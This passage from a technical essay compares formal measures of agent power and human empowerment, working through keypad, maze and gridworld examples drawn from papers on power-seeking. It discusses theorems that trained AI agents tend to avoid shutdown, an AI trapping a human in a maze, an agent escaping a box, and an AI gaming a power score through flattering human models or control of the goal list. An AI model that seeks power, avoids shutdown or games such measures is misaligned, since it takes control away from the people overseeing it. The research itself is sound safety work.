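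Empowerment depends on other agents in the same way. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built gridworlds with several people and an AI assistant. An assistant that learned to maximise one person's empowerment could significantly reduce another person's influence over the environment.

Games that last many steps may have several equilibria, and a player's POWER can differ between them. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) avoids choosing among them by having the agents learn in a fixed order. An agent representing a human first learns the best policy for each of many goals in an environment that doesn't change. A second agent, representing a powerful AI, then learns to do as well as possible against these policies, which stay fixed. Each agent's POWER is its average rescaled value when both follow the policies they have learned. The two agents'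 goals are statistically unrelated, so neither has a built-in reason to help or harm the other.

One of Harris and Suo's worlds is a maze with 31 open cells, where rewards depend on the positions of two agents, a human and an AI. With γ = 0.99, the agents' POWER had a correlation of about −0.32 across positions, which means that positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. When Harris and Suo added a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, the correlation fell to about −0.45. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's was much lower in those positions. With γ = 0.1, the rule instead raised the correlation, from −0.54 to −0.45. Both short-sighted agents lost POWER by standing next to each other, so they had a shared interest in keeping apart.

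The human's score in this maze depends on how well the AI plans. If a robot that wandered at random replaced the AI, with the maze and the human unchanged, it would rarely stay in the mouth of the corridor, and being trapped there would lower the human's score less. But the score also depends on the human's own training, unlike in the other versions of POWER described so far. The human's policies were frozen before the AI arrived, so they may not be the best responses to it. A human who had learned to stay out of the corridor could have a higher score in the same maze against the same AI.

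## Where an agent's limited knowledge and planning enter

The human's score in Harris and Suo's maze depended on the policies that training had produced, not on the best policies that exist. Turner had already seen the need for a measure that doesn't assume optimal policies, because measuring people's power by optimal value can lead to absurd conclusions. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader of their paper pick a winning lottery ticket, since any particular ticket is easy to pick. Yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

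In a short talk in June 2020, Turner (TurnTrout in the transcript) gave the example of a captive facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. The captive is probably still powerful as measured by average optimal value, because some bizarre series of twitches might incapacitate anyone who saw it. The best policy for almost any goal would be to make those twitches first and then pursue the goal. People discussing the talk online disagreed about whether such a series exists. One cited epilepsy as evidence that it might, while another found the idea plausible but perhaps not probable. The lottery ticket example raises the same problem but doesn't depend on this speculation.

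Turner proposes counting only the policies that the captive's own way of thinking would produce. He imagines a learning algorithm, perhaps one with roughly human ability, that takes a history of observations and a goal and returns a policy. The captive's power is the average success of these policies over many goals. An algorithm with roughly human ability would not come up with the twitches, so the captive has very little power by this measure.

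He thinks this also explains what power could mean in a universe where each person will only ever do one thing. Even if the captive was always going to beg for mercy, we can still ask what the same algorithm would have done with a different goal.

### Bounded-agent POWER

The appendix turns this idea into a formula. Let pol be a function that takes a reward function R and a discount rate γ and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. For γ below 1,

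POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[V_pol(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches with its first action, and V_pol is the value of continuing from s′ with the policy that pol returned for R. E averages over the goals, the environment's response and any randomness in the agent's choice. (At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues keep the policy fixed and take the limit as the discount rate used to calculate its value approaches 1.) If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

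The value comes from the real environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. This is an advantage over estimated empowerment, which was a full bit for an agent certain of a wrong keypad code. That agent's bounded-agent POWER is just under 1/2 with uniform rewards, because the door almost always jams regardless of what the agent wants. A mistaken belief can lower the score more than ignorance would. A traveller whose map swaps the names of two towns always settles in the one she likes less, so she scores 1/3, the average of the smaller of two uniform draws.

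Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an environment that has 10^(10^10) actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

The agent knows nothing at first, but it has a simulator that shows the result of any action it tries. By acting at random, it soon learns how to reach both end states on the left and the common one on the right. It has practically no chance of finding the other two, since even a billion actions per second since the Big Bang would add up to fewer than 10^27.

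The table gives POWER at γ = 1 with independent uniform rewards.

| Agent | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Can reach three end states deliberately | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Can reach all five (optimal) | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The first column follows from the averages of one, three and five draws. The left side has two end states that are easy to reach, so it is worth 2/3 to both agents. The right side has three end states for the optimal agent but effectively only one for the partly informed agent. The optimal agent therefore has more POWER on the right, and the partly informed agent has more on the left.

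Turner and colleagues conclude that a bounded agent can gain power either by improving the policies that pol returns or by moving to a state where its current policies achieve more. Learning the two rare actions raises the agent's score at the start from 3/4 to 5/6, even though the environment stays the same.

At the keypad, bounded-agent POWER is 2/3 for the agent who knows the code and 1/2 for the guesser, whose choice of code has the same chance of success for every goal. If the wires are cut, both score 1/2. These are the same scores we got in the previous section by rewriting the agents' lists of actions. Here both agents can enter the same 1,000 codes, and the difference in their scores comes entirely from pol.

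### Access, information and computation

The example with five end states combines two limitations. The agent doesn't know what the rare actions do, but it could find out from its simulator if it could search long enough. We can use the keypad to distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computation, and both from a lack of access.

If someone removes the keypad, neither agent can affect the door, and POWER falls to 1/2 for both. Ordinary POWER reflects this change because the available actions are part of the environment.

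A lack of information requires a different model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a policy can depend on what the agent has observed but not on hidden parts of the state. Suppose the hidden part is the correct code, and all 1,000 codes are equally likely. The guesser observes the same thing whichever code is correct, so it has no policy that always enters the right one, and each of its policies opens the door one time in 1,000. Averaging the best available value over uniform rewards gives the guesser 1/2, while an agent that has seen the code gets 2/3. The calculation still assumes perfect planning because it takes a maximum, but that maximum is over fewer policies.

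Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about the value of information. Under one of his definitions, an agent has more power if it can choose from a strictly larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). The guesser has only one lottery, a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the door. An agent that first reads a slip showing the code can choose any chance from 0 to 1, including the guesser's, which it gets by ignoring the slip and guessing. Free information therefore never removes an option. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average.

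Now suppose there is no slip, but a notice on the door says the code is the last three digits of 7²⁰²⁶, and the agent has one minute. The last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, so 7²⁰²⁶ ends in the same three digits as 7⁶ = 117,649, and the code is 649. An agent that notices the pattern gets in, but one that starts multiplying runs out of time and has to guess.

Both agents have read the same notice. The policy "after reading this notice, enter 649" depends only on what they have observed, so it is available to both in the partially observable model, and both get 2/3. To distinguish them, we have to ask which policy each would actually produce.

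| Situation | Ordinary POWER | Best policy given the agent's observations | Bounded-agent POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keypad | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Keypad, but no clue to the code | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Notice that the agent can't work out in time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent knows the code | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A modeller could represent the missing calculation as missing information by treating all 1,000 answers to the sum as possible until the agent has worked it out. Tarsney similarly counts cognitive improvements that extract more from existing evidence as a way of acquiring information, though he acknowledges that this involves some idealisation. The model would then give the right score, 1/2, for the agent that runs out of time. But the modeller would have to know beforehand that the agent couldn't do the sum, and pol was supposed to supply that knowledge.

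These distinctions matter for restricting a capable system. Keeping the code secret stops the guesser, but it doesn't stop an agent that can derive the code from something else it can see. Removing the keypad stops both, if there is no other way to open the door.

### What counts as the agent's own policy

The audience at TurnTrout's talk questioned whether anyone could specify pol for a real agent. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, observed that learning algorithms such as Q-learning and PPO take in a goal and a history. But most agents are the programs that such algorithms produce. A program that has finished learning an Atari game just plays it. Its network may contain a goal, and changing a few bits might change that goal, but the program has no obvious place to insert a new one.

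Turner answered that dividing an agent into an algorithm and a goal is still a useful way to understand what people mean by power, even if a person isn't literally divided that way. He agreed that this would be a serious problem for anyone trying to calculate the measure for an actual agent. Heitzig and Potham's measure similarly needs a model of how a person would pursue each goal.

Filan's objection implies that if the Atari player does the same thing whatever goal we try to give it, its bounded-agent POWER is 1/2 with independent uniform rewards, however well it plays. A program that presses buttons at random gets the same score. We could let pol stand for the training algorithm instead, which does accept different goals, but the score would then measure what training could produce, not what the finished player can do. Bounded-agent POWER therefore depends on how easily we can redirect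 an agent as well as on how skilled it is.

Ben Pace thought that a lot depended on what counts as an "attainable" policy, and he didn't know how to say which solutions a human could find and which they couldn't. The same problem arises with an AI, which might at some point become able to find a way to take much more control. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's history of observations and how long it can search, but said he had no clean answer yet.

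The two constraints correspond to limits on information and computation, and the second is easy to apply to the keypad. Suppose an agent has a perfect simulation of the door and time to test k different codes before it has to enter one. If it wants the door open, it succeeds with probability (k + 1)/1,000, which includes a last guess if the search fails. If it wants the door jammed, one test is enough to guarantee success. For k from 1 to 999,

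POWER_pol(waiting) = 1/2 + (k + 1)/6,000

After 100 tests, this is about 0.517. After 499, it is 7/12, the same as for the agent that had narrowed the code down to two candidates, and after 999 it reaches 2/3. The formula gives a degree of capability between guessing and perfect planning, but only because we specified the search method. An agent that understood how the lock worked might need no tests. Pace asked how to find out what a given agent would do.

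Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how power could change over time. An agent that gets out of a box seems to gain power, but if it already had a good plan for getting out, it may have had that power while still in the box.

Turner called this the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its power to rise on average, because it has already taken its plans into account. It sees itself gain or lose power when something surprises it, such as someone letting it out of a box it thought was too hard to escape.

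The locked room with 99 places outside illustrates his answer. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, an agent who knows the code has a POWER of 100/101 inside the room and 99/100 once the door is open, so getting out doesn't increase its POWER. The guesser starts with a POWER of about 0.50, which rises to 0.99 if the door opens and falls very slightly, to exactly 1/2, if the door jams. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average to its starting POWER. So on this measure, Miles's agent already has the power when it has a plan that it can carry out. It still has to take the plan's steps, and γ discounts for that delay, but this hardly changes POWER when the agent is patient. A measure that rose only after the escape would be too late for someone guarding the box, who would want to know about the plan before the agent used it.

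Another commenter in the online discussion applied the idea to attainable-utility penalties, suggesting that they use the agent's own expected success at each goal instead of a perfect maximiser's success. Suppose an agent could walk to a button that would make it omnipotent. If taking one step would lead it to expect to take the rest, that first step would incur a large penalty. But this could fail if the first step is also on the way to the agent's ordinary task. The agent could then expect the penalty to stop it from continuing to the button later, so the first step would incur little penalty.

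### Power-seeking without optimal agents

Turner and Tadepalli don't need to write down an agent's policy for every goal, because their notion of retargetability only requires comparing what a procedure like pol does under different settings.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the procedure's setting. The procedure favours B if it is more likely to bring about an outcome in B than one in A. It is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement of the numbers in θ turns every setting favouring A into one favouring B. By the same counting as in the earlier theorems, at least as many rearrangements of any given setting then favour B as favour A. If n rearrangements each have this effect, and no two ever lead to the same setting, then at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

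In the Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately or end up with a cherry or an apple. These three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six orders. The table gives the probability that the player survives, and each column covers two of the six orders.

| How the player chooses | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
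| Takes the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Favours better outcomes exponentially | 0.007 | 0.993 | Almost 1 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three players are more likely to survive than to die in four of the six orders. The fourth is more likely to survive in two orders and has an even chance in the other four. Only the last player isn't retargetable, so the theorem covers agents that try to do badly as well as agents that settle for a good enough result.

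However, every player in the table gets whichever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A driver who picks destinations at random may have no sensible aims, but still needs to know how to drive. The table's examples relax the assumption that agents choose well, but still assume that agents can carry out what they choose.

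Skill does matter in Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of learning algorithms. They consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to train a player that leaves the first room. Rewards in other rooms therefore never affect what it learns, and no change to the rewards for items will make its player leave. A better algorithm might train a player to stay in the first room for the key if keys were worth more than swords. Swapping the two rewards would then make the player leave to get a sword from another room.

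Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They think the learning agents of 2022 weren't dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn complex enough sequences of actions, not because their goals gave them no reason to avoid shutdown. If they are right, the same environment and range of goals could produce little power-seeking with weak training methods and much more with strong ones.

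However, Turner and Tadepalli still define power-seeking as moving to states with high average optimal value. In the environment with five end states, the partly informed agent knows how to reach two on the left and one on the right, so with uniform rewards it goes left for two thirds of its goals. An optimal agent goes right for three fifths. By their definition, the partly informed agent usually moves away from power, even though it goes to the side where it can achieve more. Measured by bounded-agent POWER, it would count as seeking power.

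Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, drop a different assumption, that a trained agent pursues the reward its designers used in training. They assume instead that the agent learns some goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that all such goals are equally likely. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

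Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. Swapping rewards among the states it can reach therefore leaves the goal consistent with everything the agent did in training. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once (Turner and colleagues let it collect a terminal state's reward forever), but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. So if a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states produces a goal that favours carrying on. With n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown. If there are ten, shutdown is the better choice for at most one goal in eleven.

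A state is suitable if the agent can return to it often enough that its discounted visits add up to more than one. If the agent needs two steps to get there and can then stay, γ must be above 1/2. For more distant states, the agent must be more patient, meaning that γ must be higher.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to recent theorems of this kind, citing both papers. Krakovna and Kramar partly meet his complaint that reassigning rewards ignores how people train agents, because they keep only goals that fit the training. But they still treat all of those goals as equally likely. Training might make some much more likely than others, for instance if agents tend to learn simpler goals, and we can't work out which by counting goals.

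Their result also doesn't cover agents that plan badly. The proof assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy for whatever goal it has learned, even in a part of the environment it has never visited. A capable agent might manage this by applying a general understanding of the world, but the model doesn't represent that understanding. If avoiding shutdown required a code that the agent had never seen and couldn't work out, the model would still treat the agent as choosing to avoid shutdown for most goals, although in practice it would almost always fail.

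## Measures built on a model of how the agent behaves

Bounded-agent POWER needs the policy an agent would produce for each goal, and Turner had no clean way to specify it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) takes this policy from a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham want an AI that increases people's power without guessing what anyone currently wants, so the AI has to estimate how many different goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the measure from axioms.

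### From goals to a score

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the door is open, and a person attains it by reaching one of them. For each goal on a list, the behaviour model gives the probability of every action the person might take while pursuing that goal. Goal attainment, C, is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the episode has ended without it. In any other state s,

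C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state if the person acts as the model predicts for goal g. Working this through to the end gives the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted by γ for each step it takes.

Heitzig and Potham choose this formula as the simplest of several that satisfy their axioms. C must depend only on the probabilities of what happens when the person pursues the goal, and these probabilities reflect the person's mistakes and ignorance. C must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. It must be less than 1 until the goal holds, which requires a discount. Other axioms make C depend on an average over next states, much as in the standard theory of choice under risk.

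Individual power combines the results for all goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The table shows how the axioms lead to this form. Here f is the function the measure applies to each attainment probability before adding up the results.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the attainment probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | Every goal on the list has the same weight |
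| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher | The score depends on a sum of f(C) over goals |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person can't attain changes nothing | f(0) = 0 |
| Reliability preference | Shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upwards, so ζ must exceed 1 |
| Delay invariance | Discounting all goals equally never changes a ranking | f is a power, C^ζ |
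| Additivity | Power in two unrelated games adds up | The logarithm |

The reliability preference is the most debatable of these. Suppose one person can guarantee either of two outcomes, while another can choose which of two coins to toss, with four different outcomes in all. The second person can make any one of the four happen with probability 1/2. At ζ = 1 both have 1 bit of individual power, but at ζ = 2 the second has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, while the first still has 1.

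Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty scores log₂ k. If one outcome happens whatever the person does, the score is 0, and if chance picks among all k outcomes with equal probability, it is −log₂ k. Suppose, for example, that a door opens or jams on the toss of a fair coin, whatever code the person enters. With those two outcomes as the goals, the person scores −1 bit. Cutting the wires so that the door always jams raises the score to 0, so an AI that chose between these two doors by this score alone would give the person the one that never opens.

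### The keypad

Take the same two goals, having the door open and having it jammed, with ζ = 1 and no discount. The informed agent can attain either goal for certain. The guesser opens the door one time in 1,000 and jams it the other 999, whichever it wants:

informed agent: log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit

guesser: log₂(0.001 + 0.999) = 0 bits

Empowerment is 1 bit for both. The table adds the other cases from the section on empowerment. (The agent that is certain of a wrong code picks at random among the rest when it wants the door jammed.)

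| Agent | Chance of opening, if that is the goal | Chance of jamming, if that is the goal | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has two candidates left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Has no idea | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | −0.003 | 1 |
| Is certain of a wrong code | 0 | 0.999 | −0.001 | −0.003 | 1 |
| Knows the code, wires cut | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

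Individual power therefore changes both when we swap the agent and when we cut the wires. Like bounded-agent POWER, it gives the right result for the agent that is certain of a wrong code. To do this, the 2025 paper uses the person's expectations to calculate how the modelled person acts, and separately uses the AI's own model of the world to calculate whether those actions succeed.

The keypad example simplifies the 2026 axioms, which require ζ above 1, γ below 1 and a list of goals that covers every state. Adding the goal "still waiting", which already holds, would raise the informed agent's score to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and the guesser's to 1 bit.

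### Individual power and empowerment

Individual power and empowerment are both measured in bits, so we can compare them directly. Proposition 3 in the 2026 paper compares them for a person who makes a single choice and for whom each possible result is a goal. At ζ = 1, a perfectly rational person's individual power is at least as large as their empowerment.

A rational person picks, for each result, the action most likely to produce it. Individual power is then log₂ Z, where Z is the sum, over all results, of the highest probability any action gives each one. Empowerment can't exceed this. Dividing those highest probabilities by Z makes them add up to 1, so they form a reference distribution, and no action makes any result more than Z times as likely as the reference does. Mutual information is never more than the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so it can't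 exceed log₂ Z, however the actions are chosen.

Individual power and empowerment can differ even for a perfect planner. If the latch sticks one time in ten after the right code, the informed agent's individual power is log₂(0.9 + 1) = 0.93 bits, while its empowerment is 0.76 bits. For ζ above 1, individual power is at least a version of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty remaining about the result once the action is known. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of choices.

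The inequality can fail for a person who isn't fully rational. The guesser has 0 bits of individual power but 1 bit of empowerment, because the guesser's chance of opening the door is lower than the best code would give. Heitzig and Potham conclude that empowerment corresponds, in a sense, to fully rational actors.

The gap can grow without limit. Suppose an AI offers a person k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. Their chance of getting what they want is 11/(k + 10).

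| Options | Chance of getting the one wanted | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.46 | 1.60 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.45 | −3.08 | 9.97 |

An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Individual power, however, is highest with ten options when the reliability preference ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham present this result as a benefit of modelling human limits, but it also depends on ζ. At ζ = 1, adding an option always raises individual power slightly, even when the person nearly always picks the wrong one.

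A person's errors of execution also affect the measure. Suppose a person orders an AI to do one of two irreversible things, but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the person's goal attainment is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once. It rises to 0.96 if the AI asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers don't match. A second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the delay. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because its calculation leaves out the person's mistakes.

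In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the grid. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and was not told which one the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the person's way. Opening the door would also raise the person's empowerment, so the experiment shows that individual power can guide a robot but not that it does so better than empowerment.

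### How much behaviour reveals about goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects the two measures through a quantity called goal revelation. An observer knows the list of N goals, considers each equally likely and watches the sequence of states while the person pursues one of them. Goal revelation is how much the observer learns, on average, about which goal the person is pursuing. It can't exceed log₂ N bits.

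Realised influence is the information that the person's actual actions provide about the states that follow. (It is a form of effective empowerment, which doesn't maximise over behaviour.) The main result puts these quantities in order:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

Realised influence can't exceed empowerment because empowerment is a maximum over possible behaviours, including the person's actual behaviour. Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

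The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. This observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds, which limits how uncertain a perfect observer could remain. If e is the person's average failure rate and H(e) the entropy of an event with that probability, then at ζ = 1, with no discount and goals that exclude one another, the floor is

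B = log₂ N − H(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

as long as e is at most (N − 1)/N, the failure rate of random guessing. For higher failure rates the floor is zero. Since e = 1 − 2^I / N, the floor rises with individual power.

The keypad shows all four quantities, again in bits.

| Agent | Floor | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has two candidates left | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 |
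| Has no idea | 0 | 0 | 0.011 | 1 |

The agent with two candidates has an average failure rate of 1/4. Half a bit of its influence comes from its random choice between the candidates when it wants the door open, which affects the door but carries no information about the goal. The guesser behaves the same way for both goals, so a person watching the door learns nothing about what it wanted. The finished Atari player in Filan's objection would also have zero goal revelation if it did the same thing whatever goal we tried to give it.

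### Influence that serves no goal

The inequalities don't hold in reverse, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which high empowerment comes with no success. A person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. A robot can make the doors work or activate a board of seven switches, but not both.

With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each of three steps. That makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. No sequence leads to a room, so the person attains no goal and the observer learns nothing about which room they wanted. With the doors, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits, but the person is now certain to reach whichever room they want. An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board by 5.30 bits, and adding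 switches or steps would increase this margin without limit.

Even a perfect planner would get nothing from the board, so this failure isn't due to a lack of skill. Empowerment counts every difference the person can make, while individual power counts only those that matter to a goal on the list.

In another example, a person keeps the same amount of influence but gets the wrong results. The person has one of two goals, and an interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections, the interface delivers the other goal 90% of the time instead. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer what the person wanted, so goal revelation doesn't change. The person's success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Empowerment doesn't change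 if the swap only exchanges what two buttons do.

A perfect planner who knew about the swap would press the other button and again succeed 90% of the time. The success rate is zero because, in the behaviour model, the person keeps pressing the button that worked before. The person's ignorance lowers the score, as it did for the traveller whose map swapped the names of two towns. The behaviour model must also specify how quickly the person would notice the swap, since that determines whether the score should recover.

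Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, the agent chose once among eight actions, each of which could lead to any of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. All five outcomes were goals, and the agent always took the action most likely to produce the one it was pursuing.

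The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Individual power averaged 1.23 bits, more than empowerment, which Proposition 3 allows for a rational agent. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree 2% of the time. When the measures' choices differed, they were usually close. The state with the highest floor ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

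Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the design favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and the agent knows what each action does, so nothing is scrambled. Useless switches or scrambling could each reduce the agreement to zero. The agents are also all rational, so the simulation never tests a worse one. If we replaced them with agents that ignored their goals, average empowerment would still be 0.585 bits, but goal revelation and the floor would be zero in every state.

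### The cost of the behaviour model

Individual power depends on the agent only through the model of its behaviour. If a guesser replaces the informed agent but the AI keeps its old model, the score stays at 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise say that their floor applies to the real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate.

Errors in the AI's model of the person can leave the person with much less power. In the menu example with ζ = 2, if the AI believes that the person is 101 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other, when the true figure is 11, it will offer 100 options and expect the person to have 4.7 bits of individual power. The person will actually have 0 bits, but would have had 1.6 if the AI had offered ten options.

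Language models are an obvious source of such behaviour models, and the evidence suggests that they err in this direction. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) compared models including GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared simulated and real first clicks on web pages. GPT's most frequent click matched people's in 71% of tasks, but the overall pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53%. The simulated clicks also varied too little and missed misunderstandings that were clear in the human data. A behaviour model that leaves out people's misunderstandings will tend to overstate what they can attain. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026)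 notes that the accuracy of such simulations varies with the task, the population and the design, so the size of the error is hard to know in advance.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for a related problem, inferring what people want from what they do. They proved that small errors in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goals, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Calculating individual power doesn't require inferring goals, so neither result carries over directly.

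Some unrealistic features of the model are deliberate. In the 2025 version, people act partly from habit and otherwise choose actions with probability proportional to an exponential of their expected success. They also expect the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this last assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. Individual power calculated this way is partly designed to shape the AI's behaviour, so it is a less suitable measure of what people can do.

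An AI that uses the score as its objective can also raise it by overestimating people's competence, without giving them any more power. Heitzig and Potham warn in both of their papers that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour and so lead to "wishful thinking".

Records of actual use could provide a check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation from two averages: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the listed goals a typical interaction satisfies. Neither requires a model of what people would do if they had other goals. Someone still has to know what each person was trying to do, and goals that people never pursue don't appear in the records. The bound can also be high when people always get the opposite of what they want, so it needs to be read alongside the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues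 recommend it only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

### The cost of the goal list

A separate problem is that every goal on the list has the same weight. Suppose we replace "open" at the keypad with 99 goals, one for each place outside. At ζ = 1, the informed agent's score rises from 1 bit to log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The guesser's score rises from 0 to 0.13 bits, because it can go anywhere in the rare case that it gets out. The gap between them grows more than sixfold, although neither has learned anything.

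Changing the list of goals can even make the switchboard score higher than the doors. In three steps, a person can set the switches to 63 patterns other than the starting one. If each of those were a goal, the board would give a perfect planner log₂ 63 = 5.98 bits of individual power, against 2 bits for the doors. The board is useless only if we assume that nobody cares about its patterns. That assumption seems obvious for a board of idle switches, but less so for the settings of a piece of software.

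Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score if it divides some goals more finely than others, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI could game the measure if it controlled the list. One remedy in the 2026 paper is to make every state of the world model a goal, so no separate list is needed. But the score then depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, as POWER does when rewards are independent.

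## Effective empowerment measured on language-model agents

Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's actual actions carry about later states. Channel capacity is instead the maximum of this information over every possible way of choosing actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* traces the distinction to Capdepuy, who pointed out that capacity does not depend on the agent's actual controller. Measuring effective empowerment requires only records of what an agent did and what happened next, while individual power requires a list of goals and a model of what a person would do to pursue each one.

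The term comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They wanted to train an assistant to increase a person's influence without working out what the person wants. Dropping the maximum made this easier, because they could only sample how the person really behaved. (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a similar quantity "on-policy empowerment".)

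### The definition and its link to reward

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, and we look at the state s⁺ a random number of steps later. Longer delays are less likely, and at γ = 0.9 the average is about ten steps. The information that the action carries is

I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[log₂ (P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s))]

The numerator is the probability for an observer who has seen the action, and the denominator is the probability for one who knows only the state and how the agent usually acts. Effective empowerment combines this quantity over all the steps the agent takes.

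Suppose an agent knows the keypad code and wants the door open on half its visits and jammed on the rest. Before the agent acts, an observer gives the door a 1/2 chance of opening. Once the observer sees the code the agent enters, the outcome is certain, so the agent scores log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The guesser scores about 0.011 bits, as before.

Myers and colleagues proved a link to reward. If E is effective empowerment and J is the average discounted reward over many goals, then for γ close enough to 1

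J ≥ (e / β) · √E

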